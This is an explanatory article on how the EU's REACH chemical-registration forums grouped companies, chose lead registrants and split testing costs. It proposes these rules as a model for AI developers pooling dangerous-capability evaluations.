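# Substance information exchange forums under REACH as a model for pooled dangerous-capability evaluation of AI

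## Chemical registration, dangerous-capability testing and free-riding

REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) is the European Union's main law on chemicals, set out in *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). It rests on the principle that companies, not public authorities, must ensure that the substances they make, import or use do not harm health or the environment. Between 2008 and 2018, it also put all companies that planned to register the same existing chemical into a substance information exchange forum (SIEF), whose members had to share safety data and the cost of producing it.

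Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a similar problem. Several of them test whether their models could help someone carry out a biological attack or break into computer networks. Good tests take money and rare expertise to design, and different developers' designs overlap. Any law that required developers to pool them would have to settle who pays, who gets access, and what to do about a company that leaves the work to others. European chemical companies followed rules on these points for a decade, and most of the rules still apply to them.

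### What REACH requires

A company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year in the EU must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The duty began on 1 June 2008, according to ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* (2022). A manufacturer outside the EU can appoint a representative in the EU to register on its behalf. The duty doesn't cover polymers, waste, radioactive substances, or uses in medicines and food.

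To register a substance, a company submits a dossier on the substance's intrinsic properties, such as its toxicity and its behaviour in the environment. Annexes VII to X of the regulation require more information as the annual volume reaches 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The requirements include a test for mutations in bacteria from one tonne and a 90-day repeated-dose study in rodents from 100 tonnes. From 10 tonnes the company must also write a chemical safety report.

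The sanction is in Article 5 of REACH, headed "No data, no market". According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, nobody may manufacture a substance in the EU or place it on the market without the required registration. A company that skips the testing therefore loses the right to sell, which is a much stronger incentive than a duty to publish a report.

A substance's toxicity is the same whichever company sells it. If twenty companies import the same solvent and each has to supply a 90-day study, then without sharing they would pay twenty laboratories to dose twenty groups of rats to answer the same question. The EU's lawmakers gave three reasons for making companies share data: a more efficient registration system, lower costs and less testing on vertebrate animals. Article 25 permits vertebrate testing only as a last resort, so a company may not repeat an existing animal study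 even if it can afford to.

Companies that register the same substance have two separate duties. They must share data, and they must file a joint submission, in which one lead registrant submits the common data for the rest. ECHA distinguishes the two, noting that membership of a joint submission shows only that companies consider their substance to be the same, and that some members submit their own data. Data sharing is limited to technical information about the substance. Article 25 forbids registrants to exchange figures on production capacity, sales volumes or market shares, which rivals could use to coordinate their behaviour.

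### From forums to inquiry

Companies pre-registered existing substances in 2008 and then had to register them by deadlines based on annual volume and hazard. The deadline was the end of November 2010 for 1,000 tonnes or more a year and for smaller volumes of the most hazardous substances, the end of May 2013 for 100 tonnes or more, and the end of May 2018 for one tonne or more. The SIEFs stopped operating on 1 June 2018, and the inquiry procedure in Articles 26 and 27 has since become the route to data sharing for all substances. In April 2026 the European Commission dropped its planned full revision of REACH.

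The forums served what the law calls phase-in substances, mostly chemicals on an official inventory of those already in commercial use in Europe. Lawmakers staggered the deadlines to spare authorities and companies a flood of work, as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1692* (2019) recalls. By the end of the ten years companies had made nearly 90,000 registrations, a figure from the trade publication Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*

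New substances never had forums. A company that wants to register one has always had to ask ECHA first whether anyone else has registered it. If someone has, ECHA passes on the contact details, and the newcomer asks the earlier registrants for the data. This process, called an inquiry, now applies to old chemicals as well. A forum brought interested companies together before a common deadline, while an inquiry puts a latecomer in touch with companies that have already paid for the studies and filed them.

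The changeover continued after 2018. Companies that had pre-registered a substance did not have to inquire until after 31 December 2019, because the European Commission reasoned that pre-registration had already served the same purpose. The old rules for data-sharing disputes also applied until that date. The duties to share data and costs continued after the forums ended. Registrants must still share fairly after they register, for instance when ECHA asks for a new study, and they may do so through informal platforms that resemble the old forums.

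The abandoned revision would have been the first general overhaul of REACH. The Commission announced it in 2020 and postponed it several times. In September 2025 the Commission produced a draft, but its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected it, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told a committee of the European Parliament that the Commission would "not open REACH at this point". Her reason was that industry needs certainty and predictability, according to Ranger's *EU REACH regulation* (2026).

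Roswall proposed to simplify the law through comitology instead, in which the Commission works with a committee of member states to amend annexes or adopt implementing rules. This could still affect data sharing. According to the National Law Review, the Commission might raise the data requirements for substances registered in low volumes, which would give small registrants more studies to share and pay for. The Commission has also used implementing acts to set data-sharing rules, on costs and joint submissions in 2016 and on the end of the phase-in in 2019. The chemicals measures that drew attention later in 2026 dealt with other matters. A package ministers approved in November covers labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026), and the roadmap the Commission updated on 31 August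 concerns restrictions on substances.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause severe harm. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives an example from biology. Researchers divide volunteers into two groups, one that may use the AI model and one that may use only web search. Both groups attempt specific steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen, and the researchers compare how many people in each group succeed.

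A model's "uplift" is the difference in success rate between people who use the model and people who use web search. In an invented example, 12 of 40 people complete a step with the model and 4 of 40 complete it with web search. The model has raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, and the difference of 20 percentage points is an estimate of the risk it adds to what the internet already offers. Groups that small would give only a rough estimate, and the need for larger ones is one reason such studies get expensive.

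Other evaluations, such as benchmarks, need no volunteers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically, that can be run on many models. Whatever the method, developers who want to find the upper limit of a harmful ability test the model before adding safeguards. Testers use prompting, software tools and additional training to bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a maximal capability evaluation and distinguishes it from testing the model with safeguards in place. It also advises developers to test with a specific attacker in mind, for example someone who has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) but lacks the computing power to retrain it much.

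Most of the work of designing a dangerous-capability test is the same regardless of whose model is tested. To test for help with a biological attack, a developer has to decide which steps are hard for an amateur, write safe tasks that stand in for those steps, pay specialists to check the tasks, and measure how well people do without AI. A second developer concerned about the same attack needs the same work done, and has to build its own test if the first keeps its test private.

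The overlap also has less wasteful causes. A developer may want to test an unreleased model without giving a rival access to it, or may not trust a test that a rival wrote. Developers also have not agreed on methods, and the Frontier Model Forum finds that current evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology". Some of that variety is probably useful, since one independent test can reveal mistakes in another.

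The comparison with chemicals is imperfect because two AI developers train different models, whereas two suppliers of acetone sell the same molecule and can rely on one toxicity result. The developers can use the same test, but each has to run it on its own model, and a reassuring result for one model is no evidence that the other is safe.

### Free-riding, public goods and club goods

Free-riding means benefiting from testing without sharing its cost. It is easier when no one can exclude companies that do not pay from the benefits.

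Something is a public good, as street lighting is, if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can keep others from using it. A club good, such as a subscription television channel, also leaves as much for the next user, but its owner can exclude people who have not paid. A second company that reads a toxicity study does not use it up, so whether safety data are a public good or a club good depends on whether their owner can exclude companies that have not paid.

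If a study costs €100,000 and five companies would each earn €150,000 from a registration that needs it, any one of them could profitably pay for it alone. But if anyone may use the study for free once it exists, the company that pays ends up with €50,000 and the other four with €150,000 each, so every company would rather wait for another to pay. If the registration were worth only €60,000 to each, no company would pay alone, although the study would be worth €300,000 to the five together.

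Exclusion alone prevents free-riding but can lead to duplicate studies. In the example of the registration worth €150,000, if the owner of the study can lock the others out and has no duty to share, each of the five companies may well commission its own study. Together they then spend €500,000, and laboratories dose five groups of animals. If the law combines exclusion with a duty to share, one study is enough, and an equal split costs each company €20,000.

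REACH takes this last course, using law to exclude companies from relying on toxicity findings that would otherwise be hard to protect. ECHA points out that copyright covers the wording of a study summary but generally not the facts and data behind it, and ECHA publishes much of the registration data online, where any competitor can read it. Article 10 of the regulation, however, requires a registrant to have "legitimate possession" of the full study report or "permission to refer" to it. A company can read that a substance damages the livers of rats, have no doubt that this is true, and still have no right to rely on the finding in its own registration.

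A company cannot legally sell a substance without a registration, so permission to use the data needed for one has a price. Companies commonly buy a letter of access, which lets them refer to shared data but usually gives them neither ownership of the full studies nor the right to see them. In this sense a REACH study is a club good, even when its conclusions are public.

The owner of a study cannot simply turn a newcomer away. Both sides must make every effort to agree, and ECHA can grant the newcomer permission to use the study if they fail. Twelve years after a company submits a study summary in a registration, any other manufacturer or importer may use that summary without compensation, which makes the study a public good, though only for registration under REACH.

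An AI evaluation does not gain a comparable status just because somebody has built it. If a developer posts a benchmark online, rivals can run it on their own models without paying towards its design. Keeping the benchmark in-house prevents this, but also excludes rivals who would gladly pay.

Suppose a law required frontier AI developers to share their dangerous-capability evaluations and disclose the results to competitors. Which of REACH's rules for grouping companies, splitting costs and granting access would work for them, and where could developers still free-ride?

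## How firms that did not know each other were grouped and found a leader

Companies that had to share data first had to find each other. For existing substances, the EU arranged this through pre-registration, a short notice that companies sent to ECHA between 1 June and 1 December 2008. Article 28, in the part of REACH that opens with *Objectives and general rules* (2015), required each company to give the substance's name and reference numbers, its own address and a contact person, and the tonnage band and deadline under which it expected to register. The company also listed any similar substances whose data might be relevant, but it did not have to supply any safety data.

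By pre-registering a substance, a company could keep selling it until its registration deadline, which for small volumes was almost ten years away. Without pre-registration, the company had to stop making or importing the substance until it had filed a full registration, according to ECHA's *Companies submitted over 2 million pre-registrations by the deadline* (2008).

Faced with that choice, companies pre-registered almost anything they might one day handle. ECHA's *List of pre-registered substances published* (2008) reports about 2.75 million pre-registrations from 65,000 companies, covering about 150,000 substances, an average of 42 per company and 18 per substance. The expected total had been 150,000 pre-registrations for 30,000 substances, according to *Substance Information Exchange Fora (SIEFs) for petroleum substances* (2009) by CONCAWE, the oil industry's environmental research body.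 ECHA also had to remove pre-registrations for articles such as shoes, which are not chemicals.

Companies had made nearly 90,000 registrations by 2018, roughly one for every thirty pre-registrations. A company that intended to register therefore shared its group with many others that never would, and it had to write to them to find out which ones also planned to register.

### From a shared identifier to a legal forum

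Each pre-registered substance had a page in REACH-IT, ECHA's online system, where a company could see who else had entered the same identifier. ECHA called the group of companies on a page a pre-SIEF. The public list gave only each substance's name, identifying numbers and earliest expected deadline, so outsiders could not see which companies had entered it.

Two companies that shared an identifier did not necessarily have the same substance, since one company's product might contain impurities that the other's did not. Companies might also have pre-registered the same substance under different identifiers. The members of a pre-SIEF had to compare their products and decide for themselves whether they were the same substance. They split a group that contained two substances, and could merge groups that had the same one. ECHA's fact sheet *Getting Started in SIEFs* (2009) advised them to record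 their reasons in case someone later challenged the decision.

Substances did not have to be identical to count as the same. The UK's Chemical Industries Association explains that companies can agree on a range, for instance of molecular weights, as long as all the data they use are valid for every product within it. A wide range lets more companies share one set of studies, but makes the studies less likely to describe all of their products. ECHA has the final say. It may split a joint submission it considers too broad, and it decides the matter if members call a competitor's substance different to keep the competitor out.

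Companies record the agreed range of compositions in a substance identity profile, and each newcomer checks its own product against it. The lead registrant's dossier states the limits of the range, and every other registrant reports its own composition separately, according to ECHA's *How to act in dossier evaluation* (2022). In *SME experiences of registration*, a presentation for a British self-help group on chemical regulation, Greenwood (2016) estimated that one substance in ten is complex enough for the check to take longer, and one in five among specialities such as dyes. The procedure depends on a composition that chemists can measure, which AI models do not have.

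Once the companies agreed that they had the same substance, their forum existed by law, and nobody had to found it or sign anything. Article 29, headed *Substance Information Exchange Forums*, made every company that had pre-registered the substance a participant, along with any company that registered it early. Businesses that used the substance and outsiders who held data on it could join too. Participants had four duties:

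- to give other participants existing studies
- to respond when others asked for information
- to work out together which further studies they needed
- to arrange for someone to carry out those studies

Each forum was also meant to settle its members' differences over the substance's hazard classification and labelling. To prevent duplicate work, Article 30 required a participant to ask the forum, before testing, whether a suitable study already existed. If none did, one participant could carry out the missing study on behalf of the others, and the rest could not run their own.

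REACH's article on the forums contains no rules on officers, votes or budgets. CONCAWE wrote that the SIEFs initially had "no formal legal structure, no communication system and no leadership".

### From existing studies to a joint submission

The European Commission, ECHA and industry associations set up the Directors' Contact Group to deal with problems of this kind. Its *Recommendations on sound SIEF management* (2014) describe the usual order of work. The active members email everyone in the forum, identify the substance and ask what studies people hold. They select the studies they want to use and compare them with what the law requires. For each gap they decide whether to commission a study, review the literature, obtain an expert statement or argue that the test is unnecessary. They also choose a suitable sample for any new test, pick a laboratory and agree how to divide the cost.

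In an invented example, one member of a forum owns a skin-irritation study, another owns a test for mutations in bacteria, and nobody has the 90-day rodent study required from 100 tonnes a year. The forum can use the first two studies immediately. It has to send ECHA a testing proposal for the third and wait for a decision, because registrants may not start the tests in the two highest tonnage bands without ECHA's decision. Members can submit their registration with the proposal in place of the result.

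The lead registrant then files the shared part of the dossier. Article 11, *Joint submission of data by multiple registrants* (2020), defines the lead as the registrant "acting with the agreement of the other assenting registrant(s)". The others later file their own information, such as their identity and the uses of the substance. ECHA advised the lead to submit early enough for the agency to check that the dossier was complete before the others filed.

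### SIEFs and consortia

Many companies used "SIEF" and "consortium" interchangeably, although the two were legally different. Companies that pre-registered a substance had to belong to its SIEF, whereas a consortium was a voluntary group whose members signed a contract to prepare registration data together. A consortium often consisted of a SIEF's most active companies, and the rest of the SIEF bought letters of access to the data. In ECHA's *Industry consortia are key for the success of REACH*, a manager at the petrochemicals company SABIC mentions a consortium of 51 companies inside a SIEF with more than 1,000 potential registrants.

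A consortium could also prepare dossiers for several related substances at once, and so work across several SIEFs. Its members still had Article 29 duties to companies outside it.

The European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015) attributes the confusion to the fact that many companies had simply bought a letter of access from a consortium and never saw a SIEF at work. Consultants carried out the study for the Commission, drawing on 1,076 telephone interviews with companies in 15 countries, 566 online survey replies, 104 interviews or written responses from authorities, associations and other stakeholders, and 56 in-depth interviews with companies. Among the telephone respondents that had registered in 2013, 40.2% of large companies and 20.6% of small and medium-sized ones belonged to a consortium.

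Joining a consortium was less voluntary for some small companies than it appeared from the contract. In the online survey, 31% of small and medium-sized companies saw no particular value in a consortium except that they had to join to have a say in the dossier, compared with 14% of large companies. Large companies were more likely to value the contract itself, which protected their intellectual property and set out each member's responsibilities. Some consortia refused to sell a letter of access to companies that had not joined.

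Consortia seem to have made communication easier. Of 27 national authorities, 19 had heard companies complain about communication in SIEFs, and 8 about communication in consortia. Among 26 industry associations, the numbers were 20 and 11. These figures count the bodies that had heard a complaint, so they don't show how many companies had trouble.

The SABIC manager went further and said that SIEFs generally "do not work unless there are parties willing to form a consortium". That was probably true of the very large SIEFs SABIC belonged to, but it wasn't true everywhere. When ECHA surveyed small and medium-sized companies that had registered for the first time in 2013, 11 of the 16 lead registrants among them reported that no consortium was involved.

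### How large the forums were

A SIEF could look very large in 2009 but turn out to be small when its members registered. Hydrogen peroxide had about 1,000 pre-registrants, and some of SABIC's SIEFs had 3,000 to 4,000 participants. Yet most SIEFs consisted of four to nine companies, according to an ECHA analysis cited in the European Commission study. Even calcium dihydroxide and ethanol, among the most widely registered substances, had only a little over 400 registrants each. At the 2018 deadline, companies completed 32,515 registrations for 10,708 substances, or about three per substance, according to ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018).

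A forum of frontier AI developers would be much more like these small groups than like the ethanol SIEF. Its members would already know of each other, so most of the work of tracing and sorting participants would be unnecessary, but they would still have to decide who does the testing.

That tracing could involve thousands of legal entities. CONCAWE volunteered to organise the SIEFs for 571 petroleum substances and for sulphur. When it downloaded the lists in January 2009, it found 56,973 active pre-registrations from 8,205 legal entities, only 223 of which belonged to its member companies. Non-members had made ten times as many pre-registrations as it expected, and more than 1,000 came with a comment that the company did not intend to register.

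CONCAWE grouped the petroleum substances with similar characteristics into 20 categories and combined the forums in each category into what it called a "Super-SIEF". In March 2009 it wrote to all participants to ask whether they meant to register and in what volume. Few replied, so it sent a reminder at the end of April. Even then, the answers covered only 12,492 pre-registrations, roughly a fifth of the total. Companies confirmed that they would register in 3,691 of these cases and that they would not in 4,851, and gave no definite answer in the rest.

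CONCAWE decided to treat companies that had answered neither letter as "dormant". It could not remove them, because each remained a participant until its own deadline had passed and might still change its mind. The price of the dossier also depended on how many companies would eventually register, so CONCAWE had to assume a number when it set its licence fee.

Companies outside CONCAWE held most of the unpublished data on sulphur, and their data was better than CONCAWE's. CONCAWE was willing to let one of them manage the joint dossier, but they declined, and CONCAWE then prepared it itself.

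### How a leader emerged, and why often none did

ECHA's online system let a company volunteer as "SIEF formation facilitator" when it pre-registered. The law does not mention this role. According to HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, it was a way of "getting things started". The facilitator contacted the other companies and helped them organise. Some volunteers did nothing, and ECHA also warned in a fact sheet that facilitators might use the position to make money or hold up the work. ECHA suggested that members ask such a facilitator to stand down by a set date, or work around the company.

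A joint submission needs a lead registrant, which is a legal role, but REACH has no rule for choosing the company that fills it. ECHA expected the lead to be the company most involved with the substance, which might be the largest producer or the owner of the most data. In *The Clock is Ticking*, Ireland's safety regulator, HSA, expected it to be a company with the earliest deadline. If nobody volunteered, ECHA's guidance offered the EU manufacturer or importer with the greatest capacity as a possible default. But members had to agree on the lead themselves, and ECHA made clear that it would not choose for them.

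At the 2010 and 2013 deadlines, the main data owner typically managed the SIEF and became lead registrant, according to the Directors' Contact Group. Large companies often took the lead on many substances. DSM, a Dutch chemicals group, told ECHA that it was leading 25 of the 81 SIEFs it was then in. Companies sometimes competed for the role, as Greenwood reported, and members had to ask ECHA or a national authority for help when they did not find a candidate credible.

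ECHA's executive director, Geert Dancet, said that most SIEFs had not yet formed in early spring 2009 because companies were struggling to communicate (Cosmetics Design, *Industry advised to speed up its REACH preparations*, 2009). He wanted SIEFs with members facing the 2010 deadline to be working by the end of the summer.

Greenwood's presentation shows why a company might prefer somebody else to lead. The lead had to find a consultant, get legal advice, draw up agreements, identify missing data and book laboratories. If few other registrants came forward, it had to pay the whole cost in advance and recover part of it later. After filing, it had to keep answering price requests, selling letters of access and accounting for the costs, in principle until the data became free to use 12 years later. Other companies could pay for access once the work was finished, and Greenwood observed that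 many waited for a lead to "step forward and do everything".

Timing made this worse in forums with mixed tonnages. A company importing five tonnes a year did not have to register until 2018, so it had little reason to help a large producer prepare for the 2010 deadline. Small companies also had few people to spare. In ECHA's *Survey of 2013 SME registrants* (2014), 39% of respondents had less than one half-time employee working on EU chemicals rules.

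In the same survey, about 70% of respondents had no difficulty with the management of their SIEF, and 11 of the 16 lead registrants said they had enough resources for the role. All 16 had contacted every member of their SIEF, but seven said the members had not responded. ECHA sent the survey only to companies that had successfully registered, so the results leave out companies that gave up because nobody would lead their SIEF. Of the 667 companies that received the survey, 143 replied.

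### What companies expected before the 2018 deadline

The clearest figures on reluctance to lead come from the European Commission study's online survey in early 2015. Of the 97 companies that answered the question about the 2018 deadline, 60 (62%) expected to lead no SIEF. The share was lower for the earlier deadlines, at 53 of 118 companies (45%) in 2010 and 52 of 111 (47%) in 2013. The study's table labels its figures as percentages, but they add up to the number of respondents. Over 40% of respondents expected never to take a very active part in preparing a dossier, and a further 22% expected to do so rarely.

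A high share of companies that lead no SIEF need not be a problem, because each SIEF needs only one leader and one company can lead many. Thirteen of the 97 respondents expected to lead more than ten SIEFs each. The larger worry was that SIEFs would be smaller in 2018, with fewer possible leaders in each, and that more members would be registering for the first time. The consultants feared that in some new SIEFs nobody would become active and companies would register late or not at all. In the in-depth interviews, companies that wanted to start work on 2018 registrations said they sometimes struggled to find other members to work with.

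The survey is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Trade associations and the specialist press circulated it, so companies chose whether to take part, and only about a sixth of the 566 respondents answered the question about leading in 2018. Those who did were predicting their behaviour three years ahead. Companies went on to register 10,708 substances at the last deadline, and each joint submission among them must have had a company leading it. The registration count does not measure how many substances disappeared from the market because everyone waited.

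### When ECHA names the company that tests

ECHA will not choose a lead registrant, but it can choose which company carries out a test. Until the forums ended, Article 30 of REACH let it do so when the members of a SIEF needed a new study and could not agree on who should do it. Article 53, which still applies, gives ECHA a similar power after registration.

When ECHA checks a dossier or examines a testing proposal and decides that the registrants must supply a study, they have 90 days to agree who will carry it out and to tell ECHA. According to ECHA's guide, they name one company for each test on an online form, and the same company may take on all the tests. If ECHA receives no name or several names for a test, it designates one of the registrants. That company tests on behalf of everyone, sends the others a copy of the full study report and can claim their shares of the cost. Article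 40 of REACH sets the same 90-day limit when several registrants have proposed the same test.

By this stage ECHA knows who has registered and exactly which study is missing. In early 2009 it knew neither for most substances. If it had picked a lead registrant from the pre-registration list then, it could easily have picked a company that never intended to register. To assign AI evaluations, an authority would likewise need to know which developers the duty covered and be able to specify the test.

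Once ECHA has adopted its decision, a registrant cannot avoid the duty by stopping production or moving to a lower tonnage band. It can appeal to ECHA's Board of Appeal within three months, but an appeal suspends only the parts of the decision it challenges. The deadlines for the other tests still apply. If the board upholds the decision, it sets a new deadline for the contested studies, and the registrants must again tell ECHA who will carry them out.

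## How the testing bill is split

REACH requires companies to share the cost of both new and existing studies in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way. The law does not define these terms, and until 2016 companies largely had to interpret them on their own.

According to the 2015 European Commission study, companies commonly considered a split fair if the same mechanism applied to everyone, and non-discriminatory if anyone could take part. A single price of €50,000, available to any company, would meet both criteria. Spread over one year's volume, that price would come to €10 per kilogram for a company that imports 5 tonnes and one cent per kilogram for a company that makes 5,000 tonnes.

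National authorities most often heard companies complain that SIEF participants demanded too much money for data. Of the 27 authorities in the study, 22 had heard this complaint. Only 9 of 26 industry associations had heard it about SIEFs, though 15 had heard it about consortia. Companies often received no detailed breakdown of the costs, so they could not tell whether a high price was justified.

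In October 2014 industry and the authorities, working through the Directors' Contact Group, tried to settle how costs should be split with 42 non-binding recommendations, *Fair, Transparent and Non-Discriminatory Cost Sharing in SIEFs* (2014). The group considered it unfair, in normal circumstances, to charge one flat fee across all four tonnage bands. It wanted companies with the same data requirements to pay the same price, regardless of how well they negotiated.

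The European Commission introduced binding rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016). It did so because, according to the second recital, data sharing under REACH was "falling short of expectations" and small and medium-sized companies had suffered most. The regulation took effect in late January 2016, when the SIEFs had little more than two years left. It still applies to companies that share data through the inquiry procedure.

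### What companies must put in their agreement

Companies that share data must list each piece of data in a written agreement, along with its cost, the REACH requirement it meets and why it meets that requirement. They must also list and justify administrative costs, such as those of running the agreement and the joint submission. A sample breakdown by ECHA includes €3,000 for a study, €130 for administration related to that study, €1,000 for correspondence about the joint submission, and €150 for the token, a code that lets a company join the submission online.

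With such a list, a newcomer can check each item on a bill. It can ask why it should pay for a study that its tonnage band does not require, or whether an owner is charging it the full cost of a study that several other companies also use. ECHA considers it a breach of the rules to charge one company the full cost of a shared study or to charge a generic fee for the whole package. Companies may recover their costs but may not profit from data sharing.

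Each company pays only for information that it must submit. An importer of five tonnes a year does not contribute to the 90-day rodent study required at 100 tonnes or more, or to the cost of meetings about it. A company that already has valid data on a property does not have to buy someone else's. Earlier registrants also may not charge a newcomer for compiling the information that shows whether its product is the same substance.

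This rule is harder to apply when large producers have skipped a basic test because they had a more demanding one. A small importer then has to rely on the demanding study, although the law requires only the basic test. ECHA suggests that the importer pay a share of what the basic test would have cost, so that it doesn't pay for data beyond its own requirements and no second animal test is needed.

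Companies must record their costs and any payments from newcomers every year. They must keep the records for at least 12 years after the latest submission of a study and show them free of charge to any party to the agreement who asks. The 12-year minimum matches the period for which an owner can charge for a study.

Many agreements were already in place by 2016, and their members had not always kept such records. The European Commission allowed them to waive itemised costs and a reimbursement mechanism if every member agreed. The waiver binds a newcomer only if it consents in writing. If the newcomer asks for an older study, the earlier registrants must prove what the study cost, and they must make every effort to itemise other past expenses.

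If companies cannot agree on a cost-sharing model, each pays an equal share of the costs required for its own participation, and earlier participants still receive refunds when newcomers pay. This default makes it harder for a data owner to hold out for a formula that favours it, but it does not settle the value of the owner's study, which can matter more than the formula.

### What an old study is worth

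Before companies put a price on a study, they judge whether it is good enough to use. Many apply a scale that the toxicologist Klimisch and colleagues proposed in 1997. A score of 1 means the study is reliable without restrictions, 2 means it is reliable with restrictions, 3 means it is not reliable, and 4 means the report has too little detail to judge. ECHA recommends payment only for studies that score 1 or 2. Owners of weaker studies can still receive compensation if companies combine several such studies to meet a requirement that none could meet alone.

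The companies then choose between historic cost and replacement cost. Historic cost is what the owner paid for the study, which a laboratory invoice can usually prove. Replacement cost is what the same study would cost today, which the companies can estimate from three independent quotations or from a published survey of laboratory prices. Replacement cost is useful when the invoices are lost or the owner did the work in its own laboratory.

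The choice between historic and replacement cost can make a large difference to the price of an old study. In 2014 the Directors' Contact Group described replacement cost as the most common approach. The consultants' study for the European Commission reported complaints that owners priced old studies, done for other purposes, as if they had commissioned them for REACH. Replacement cost can bring an owner more than it ever spent, which seems to conflict with the rule against profit. Historic cost avoids this, although owners may add inflation.

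ECHA illustrates the method with two invented studies of the same property. One, from 2001, follows international test guidelines and good laboratory practice, a quality standard for laboratories. The other, from 1984, does not follow that standard and lacks details such as the sex and weight of the animals.

| | 2001 study | 1984 study |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary and main tests | €135,000 | €135,000 |
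| Deduction for no good laboratory practice | – | −€15,000 |
| Deduction for other defects | – | −€5,000 |
| Chemical analysis | €13,500 | €9,800 |
| Administration | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Risk premium (10% of experimental costs) | €14,850 | €12,480 |
| **Value** | **€173,350** | **€147,280** |

The older study is valued at 85% of the better one, because both valuations start from the same price for the tests and the deductions are modest. The regulation doesn't set the size of such deductions, so companies have to negotiate them.

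The risk premium compensates a study's owner for having paid for a test that might have failed, a risk avoided by latecomers, who buy a result they know to be usable. ECHA accepts the premium mainly for substances that are difficult to test, such as those with a variable composition, and expects the owner to justify both the premium and its rate. A company that bought a finished study took no such risk and should not charge the premium. If a test did fail before a second attempt succeeded, the companies can share the cost of the failed test instead of paying a premium.

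The price also depends on what the buyer may do with the study. In another of ECHA's examples, based on the €173,350 study, a company that receives full rights to the report pays €31,534. A company with a letter of access for REACH alone pays €15,300, and one with a letter valid for regulators worldwide pays €21,420.

### Seven companies and one study

Once the companies have agreed on a study's value, the simplest split is an equal one. In ECHA's basic example, seven companies need a study worth €210,000, which one of them owns. Each share is €30,000, so the other six pay the owner €180,000 in total and the owner bears the remaining €30,000. If the owner left itself out of the calculation, the other six would pay €35,000 each and the owner would bear none of the cost.

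Suppose an eighth company now registers the substance. It pays an equal share of the €210,000, which is €26,250. The seven earlier companies, including the owner, split that payment equally. Each gets €3,750 back, which lowers its own share from €30,000 to €26,250.

If *n* companies have shared a cost *C* equally, the next one pays *C*/(*n* + 1) and each earlier company gets back *C*/(*n*(*n* + 1)). The refunds shrink quickly as the group grows. If *C* is €210,000, a twentieth company would pay €10,500, and each of the other nineteen would receive about €553. The European Commission's regulation therefore lets companies take into account that some refunds would cost more to process than they are worth.

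### When another company owns a weaker study

The calculation changes if one of the original seven companies, company B, has its own usable but weaker study. ECHA values company A's study at €210,000 and B's at €140,000. The companies base their registration on A's study but include B's as well.

B pays in proportion to the difference in value between the two studies. The difference is €70,000, a third of the value of A's study, so B owes a third of the normal €30,000 share, or €10,000. A would otherwise lose the remaining €20,000, so the seven companies split it equally and each bears another €2,857.

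B therefore pays €12,857, and each of the five companies without data pays €32,857. A receives €177,142 and in effect bears about the same cost as each of those five. Compared with what would happen if B had no study, B saves €17,143, and each of the other six companies is €2,857 worse off.

The owner of a study valued at €140,000 therefore gets only a modest discount, because the group needed only one good study and already had it. Companies may instead agree to exempt any company that has an adequate study of its own. B would then pay nothing and the other six would pay €35,000 each. Before they agree on a rule, companies with data and companies without it have opposite interests, and neither rule is obviously unfair.

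### Prices by tonnage band

Because data requirements rise with tonnage, companies usually set a separate price for each tonnage band. In ECHA's example, ten companies share data that cost €1,420,000. Five of them register more than 1,000 tonnes a year and pay €250,000 each, together covering 88% of the cost. Three register between 100 and 1,000 tonnes and pay €50,000 each, and two register less than 100 tonnes and pay €10,000 each.

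Equal sharing would produce these prices if most of the money went on studies that only the largest companies need. Suppose the basic studies cost €100,000, the extra studies required from 100 tonnes cost €320,000, and those required from 1,000 tonnes cost €1,000,000. All ten companies share the basic studies at €10,000 each, eight share the next set at €40,000 each, and five share the last set at €200,000 each. In total, a company pays €10,000 if it is below 100 tonnes, €50,000 if it is between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and €250,000 if it is at 1,000 tonnes or more.

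Administration costs the group another €10,000, which is split much more evenly across the bands. The lead registrant charges €1,300, €800 or €550 depending on the band, which brings the price of a letter of access to €251,300, €50,800 or €10,550. According to ECHA, the proportions will vary by substance, and the companies must be able to justify them.

### Setting a price before anyone knows who will pay

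In these examples the number of companies is known from the start, but a real lead registrant had to guess it. ECHA describes a case in which 100 companies had shown interest in a substance and the dossier cost €1,000,000. Thirty said they would register in the highest band. The lead registrant cautiously assumed that only 20 would, and set the price at €50,000 each. If only ten had registered, it would have been €500,000 short.

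Twenty companies register by the 2010 deadline and cover the cost. Two more join them in the highest band in 2012 and pay €50,000 each, and three join the band below before the 2013 deadline and pay €25,000 each. Those five payments total €175,000. ECHA checks the dossier and demands further work, which costs €80,000. The companies also set aside €10,000 for updates, which leaves €85,000 to return in 2018.

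They divide this sum in the same proportions as the original prices. Each of the 22 companies in the highest band counts as one unit and each of the three in the band below counts as half a unit, which makes 23.5 units. The refund is €3,617 for a company in the highest band and €1,808 for one in the band below. A company that paid €50,000 in 2010 gets back, after eight years, about 7% of what it paid.

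Early registrants therefore lend money to later ones without interest. Some SIEFs compensated by charging latecomers extra, often about 10% of the original price for each year of delay. At that rate, a letter of access that cost €20,000 in 2010 would cost €36,000 in 2018. In the European Commission study, companies reported that by 2013 a letter for 100 to 1,000 tonnes sometimes cost almost as much as one for more than 1,000 tonnes had in 2010.

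Supporters argued that the surcharge compensated early registrants for lost interest and encouraged others to register sooner. But inflation had not exceeded 3.1% in any year since 2010, and the law gave small-volume companies until 2018 to register. ECHA's Board of Appeal ruled against such increases in December 2014, in a case about vanadium. In 2015, service providers told the consultants that SIEFs still imposed them, even in new agreements.

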